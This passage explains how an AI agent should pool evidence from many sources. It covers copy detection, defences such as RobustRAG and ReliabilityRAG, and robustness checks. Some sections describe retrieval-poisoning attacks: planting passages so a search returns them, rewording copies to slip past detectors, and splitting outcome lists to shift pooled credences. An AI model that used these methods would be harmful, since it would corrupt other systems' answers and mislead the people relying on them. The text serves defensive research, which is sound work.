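The agent has to group the other documents in the same way. If all three documents at 0.2 repeat one press release from the carrier, there are only two origins, and the linear, geometric and multiplicative pools are 0.55, 0.60 and 0.69. Grouping only some of the copies can make the result worse. If the agent merges the three honest reprints but fails to recognise seven reworded versions of the rumour as copies, the linear pool is 0.81 and the geometric pool is 0.85, both higher than with no grouping.

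### Recognising copies

Copying is common even without an attacker. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. In a sample of 150 linked pairs, 52 were copies of the same news-agency story and 40 came from newspapers with the same owner. Another 27 were false matches, caused by shared text such as login pages.

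Their detector compares five-word sequences. It linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models reworded. Even with a 92% detection rate, an attacker who sends ten copies has a 57% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰) that at least one passes as a new source. In the example above, one undetected copy raises the geometric pool from 0.38 to 0.51 and the multiplicative pool from 0.12 to 0.56.

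To catch reworded copies, Metales and colleagues measured what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later article were missing from an earlier one on the same topic. They treated the later article as a copy if less than 40% of these items were new. This test caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on the model that reworded them, and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. When the rewriting model added invented details, the test caught 74%. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists usually add facts of their own.

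Bara's proof about copies and independent confirmation implies that no test of the text can fully solve this problem. Suppose two sources that are each right 70% of the time both report "yes", and the prior is one half. The correct credence is 0.70 if one source copied the other and 0.845 if they reported independently, so any single answer is off by at least 0.07 in one of the two cases. Bara also tested a method that groups reports by how similar their meanings are. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of original documents changed it by only 0.04.

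The agent therefore needs records of where its information came from. It can check its own logs to see which subagent read which document, but for web pages it must rely on publication times, ownership and credited sources, which an attacker can falsify. Bara adds that even documents with separate origins may share a cause of error that nobody has recorded.

The agent also has to decide which number represents a group. The earliest version is a safe choice for web pages, because an attacker can join an honest article's group by publishing an altered copy. For repeated readings by the agent's own subagents, using only the earliest version discards useful information. In the yes/no test by Shao and colleagues, when the correlation between a source's three reports was 0.3, the mean squared distance from the correct credence was 0.024 when counting only the first report and 0.005 when counting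 each source's majority verdict once.

Counting a claim's origins is a poor substitute for judging the evidence. In a simulated news stream, Metales and colleagues tested a rule that accepted any claim with three reports. It accepted every copied falsehood but only a quarter of the true claims. Requiring reports from two separate groups still let in 57% of the copied falsehoods and rejected half of the true claims.

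Grouping worked better as a step before a language model judged each claim. In a test with 15,084 real articles and inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims when given every report. When given one report per detected group, it accepted 9% of false claims spread by exact copies, 14% by reworded copies and 34% by copies with invented details. Its acceptance rate for true claims also fell by 2.4 percentage points, and Llama 3.2's fell by 10. Neither detector helps when separate outlets agree to spread the same falsehood without copying one another.

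### Planted passages

An attacker who plants passages in the collection that an agent searches needs the search to return them for the chosen question and the model to give the chosen answer after reading them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five texts per question among about 2.7 million others, and the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions in one dataset.

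The other 2.7 million texts gave little protection because most of them never reached the model. If a search returns five passages and the attacker wrote all five, no pooling rule can recover the truth from them.

Later work has varied both the attack and the system. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one planted text per question and still reports higher success than earlier attacks. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) finds that existing attacks are much less effective on systems that split documents into chunks and re-rank search results, although an attack designed for such systems does considerably better. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports success rates from 47% for GPT-5.3 to 93% for Llama 4. Each model had only 15 trials, so those rates represent 7 and 14 successes, and the ranking of models with closer results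 is unreliable.

An attack's success rate also depends on whether a response must endorse the attacker's answer or only mention it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, gave Llama-3-8B five retrieved passages for each of 100 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. With one planted passage, 60 responses contained the attacker's answer, but a second language model judged that only 35 endorsed it. Others mentioned it while questioning or rejecting it. With five planted passages, 96 responses contained it.

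### When one model reads everything

An agent may put all the documents into one prompt and ask for a single answer. The model then does the pooling, and its response to copies can be erratic. Metales and colleagues tested four models on claims about invented people, so that the models had no knowledge of their own to rely on. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted:

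| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, labelled as one wire story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models accepted far more claims after three copies of a report than after one, even when a label said the copies were a single source. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost any single report, so removing copies could not help it much. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to differences in wording than to exact repetition, and an attacker can easily produce different wordings.

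Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected in response to the label. Three copies of a story should count as much as one, so the label should have returned the model to about 64%. Instead, the model rejected every true claim along with every false one. A note about shared origin can therefore make a model discard good evidence.

Models have similar trouble with documents that are related but not copies. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that language models give too much weight to several papers from the same clinical trial. It also cites an earlier result that paraphrased repetition can persuade a model more than separate supporting documents do. Reviewers of medical evidence avoid this by grouping all the papers about a trial and counting them as one study, while keeping the useful details from each.

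A document may also conflict with what the model already believes. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, ran more than ten million trials on twelve models. They describe the change in the log-odds between two answers as

final log-odds = w × initial log-odds + effect of the document

A Bayesian would have w = 1. In the arithmetic tests, the models had values from 0.20 to 0.65, so they gave up much of their initial opinion when outside evidence arrived. Suppose a model begins with a credence of 0.9 that a delivery will be on time, then reads a document that should quadruple the odds of lateness. Its credence should fall to 0.69, but with w = 0.4 it falls to 0.38.

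Asking the model to check a document before using it may not help. On some logic problems, models adopted 93% to 100% of the suggested answers they had correctly rejected when asked about them separately. For such checks to affect the result, the agent's program should remove the documents that fail them instead of relying on the model to ignore them.

General warnings can make planted documents more effective. Dahal and Xiong added an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, the share of answers that endorsed the attacker's claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on a second set of questions.

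### Reading each document separately

A planted passage has less influence if the model never reads it alongside the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence called RobustRAG on this idea. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and a program combines the answers. For multiple-choice questions, the program takes a majority vote. For free text, it either keeps the keywords that appear in enough of the answers or adds up the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word when it reads each passage separately.

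Adding up the probabilities is a form of linear pooling, in which no passage can add more than 1 to a word's total. If the leading word is ahead by more than the number of planted passages, they can't change the choice. The same arithmetic applies to the delivery. If the agent reads ten documents and every honest one gives lateness a probability of 0.2, three planted documents that report 1 would raise the agent's credence from 0.20 to 0.44 without changing its answer. Four could raise it above one half.

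Xiang and colleagues could prove that the system would answer about 70% of the multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of the short-answer ones correctly, whatever a single planted passage among ten contained. The system did better than this worst-case guarantee against two known attacks, which succeeded at most 15% of the time. When five of the ten passages were planted, they could not guarantee any correct answers.

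Without an attack, the method lowered scores by at most 7 percentage points on questions, but by up to 15 points on a 100-point scale for writing short biographies. The method also needs a separate model call for each passage or small group of passages.

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, reduced the loss of accuracy. Their method also gets a separate answer from each document, and then uses another model to find which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions and, if there is a tie, prefers those that the search engine ranked higher. The main model then reads the remaining documents together. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, the accuracy on one set of questions was:

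| Method | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Two methods use numerical representations of the documents to find the majority. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares small subsets of the retrieved texts and chooses one that lies close to most of the others. On one dataset with 20% of the retrieved texts planted, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model and drops documents far from the majority.

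The guarantees of the four methods differ in what they promise and in how many planted documents they allow:

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Planted documents allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | A correct answer, proved separately for each question | Fewer than the useful honest ones |
| Shen and colleagues | Very probably no planted document among those kept, if there are many documents and few errors in spotting contradictions | Up to one fifth, or just under half if the method spots contradictions perfectly |
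| Tan and colleagues | A limit on how far the combined text can shift in meaning | Few enough that most subsets contain none |
| Quan and colleagues | No planted document among those kept | Under half, if their internal effects differ enough from those of honest documents |

The number of planted documents that Tan and colleagues' method can tolerate depends on the size of the subsets. With ten documents and subsets of two, it can tolerate two planted documents, because 28 of the 45 pairs are clean, but not three, because only 21 pairs would be clean.

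All four methods work only if honest documents outnumber planted ones, so they can fail when sources are copied. In the opening example, seven copies of the rumour would form the largest consistent set, and Shen and colleagues' method would discard the three honest documents. The agent should therefore group documents by origin before it looks for a majority.

Reading documents separately also has a drawback when an answer depends on facts from several of them. Dahal and Xiong adapted RobustRAG's keyword method to HotpotQA, where many questions need more than one passage. The method prevented 15 answers that contained the attacker's answer but introduced 15 others that did. On the second set of questions, it reduced the number of such answers by a net 22.

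Filtering can also make the pooled probability more certain than it should be. A document may disagree with the majority because it contains better information, like a message from a driver whose truck has broken down, and removing it leaves only documents that agree with one another. *ShieldRAG* (2026) describes a less drastic method, which takes a candidate answer from each document and runs a second search for evidence on each answer. An agent could likewise look for a notice from the port itself before deciding how much weight to give the rumour about the port.

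### Rewriting the list of outcomes

An attacker can also change the result without adding evidence, by splitting one option into two. Suppose two sources each give a late delivery a probability of 0.5. The attacker splits "late" into two versions on which the sources disagree. The first source gives them probabilities of 0.49 and 0.01, and the second 0.01 and 0.49. Geometric pooling now lowers the probability of a late delivery from 0.50 to 0.22, a much larger drop than in the earlier example with a customs hold and a depot closure. Multiplicative pooling lowers it to 0.04, and linear pooling leaves it at 0.50.

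We can work out how far a split will move the equal-weight geometric pool. Let s₁ and s₂ be the shares of the outcome that the first source gives to the two versions, and t₁ and t₂ the second source's shares. Then

new pooled odds = old pooled odds × [√(s₁t₁) + √(s₂t₂)]

The factor in brackets is 1 when the sources divide the outcome in the same way, and smaller otherwise. Here it is 2√(0.98 × 0.02) = 0.28. Splitting an outcome can therefore lower its geometric pool but never raise it. An attacker who wants to raise the probability of lateness has to split "on time" instead.

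Suppose a courier company's web page lists the possible outcomes as "late", "on time by road" and "on time by rail", and the agent copies this list. If one source expects the parts to come by road and the other by rail, with the same numbers as above, the geometric pool for lateness rises from 0.50 to 0.78. The agent then books the company's courier, even though neither source thinks a delay is more likely than before.

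The agent can prevent this by writing the list itself, based on the decision it has to make, before it reads any outside documents. If the only choice is whether to book a courier, the options "late" and "on time" are enough.

Linear pooling is immune to such splits only if the sources' own credences stay the same when the list changes. Some evidence suggests that language models' answers depend on the list. Metales and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with "Unsure" as a third option beside "True" and "False". For false claims backed by one report, the share that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted as true fell from 64% to 11%. Phi4 accepted 33% of them, up from 21%, and no longer answered "False" to any. These are answers rather than credences, and "Unsure" doesn't split an outcome in two, so we can't infer how large the effect would be for the delivery.

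Even a small effect of this kind could matter. Suppose a model reports a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on its real credence and 20% on an equal split across the listed options. If its real credence in lateness is 0.20, it reports 0.26 when the options are "late" and "on time". If the list instead has five causes of lateness and one "on time", its reports for the five causes add up to 0.33. If every source does this, the linear pool shifts by the same amount.

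### Three checks

An agent can test its own pool for these weaknesses by changing the inputs and pooling again.

The agent leaves out each source in turn and notes how much its credence changes. It should remove related documents as a group, because removing a single copy may reveal very little. With seven copies of the rumour, removing one lowers the geometric pool only from 0.75 to 0.73, while removing all seven lowers it to 0.20.

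If one model reads all the documents, the agent should follow Dahal and Xiong's procedure by deleting the chosen passages, keeping the others in the same order, and not letting the search replace the deleted ones. If the result changes a lot, it depends on the deleted passages, but that doesn't show they are dishonest. Dahal and Xiong also tested planted passages that mislead a model only in combination with a genuine one, and removing either passage in such a pair would reverse the answer. After a large change, the agent should look for evidence from another origin, especially if the decision would change too.

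An exact copy of a source contains no new evidence, so adding one shouldn't change the agent's credence. If the agent enters the subagent's 0.80 twice alongside the tool's 0.30, the linear pool rises from 0.55 to 0.63, the geometric pool from 0.57 to 0.66 and the multiplicative pool from 0.63 to 0.87. With a threshold of 0.60, all three would lead the agent to book a courier. If the agent groups the two copies as one source, the pools stay at their original values.

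The agent should repeat the test with a reworded copy, which simple text comparison would miss. If a model reads all the sources at once, the agent should also vary the number of copies, since three copies persuaded Llama 3.2 and phi4 more easily than ten did. It should then add a report it knows is independent. If that doesn't change the credence either, the agent may be ignoring real corroboration.

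To test whether the option list affects the result, the agent asks about the same outcome with three lists: "late" and "on time", a list that splits "late" by cause, and a list that splits "on time" by route. It adds up the probability of lateness under each list and compares the totals. It should compare each source's own totals before the pooled ones. If a source's total changes, the agent can average that source's answers over several wordings or always use the same list. If the sources' totals stay the same but the pooled total changes, the pooling rule caused the change, and the agent should pool "late" and "on time" directly or use linear pooling.
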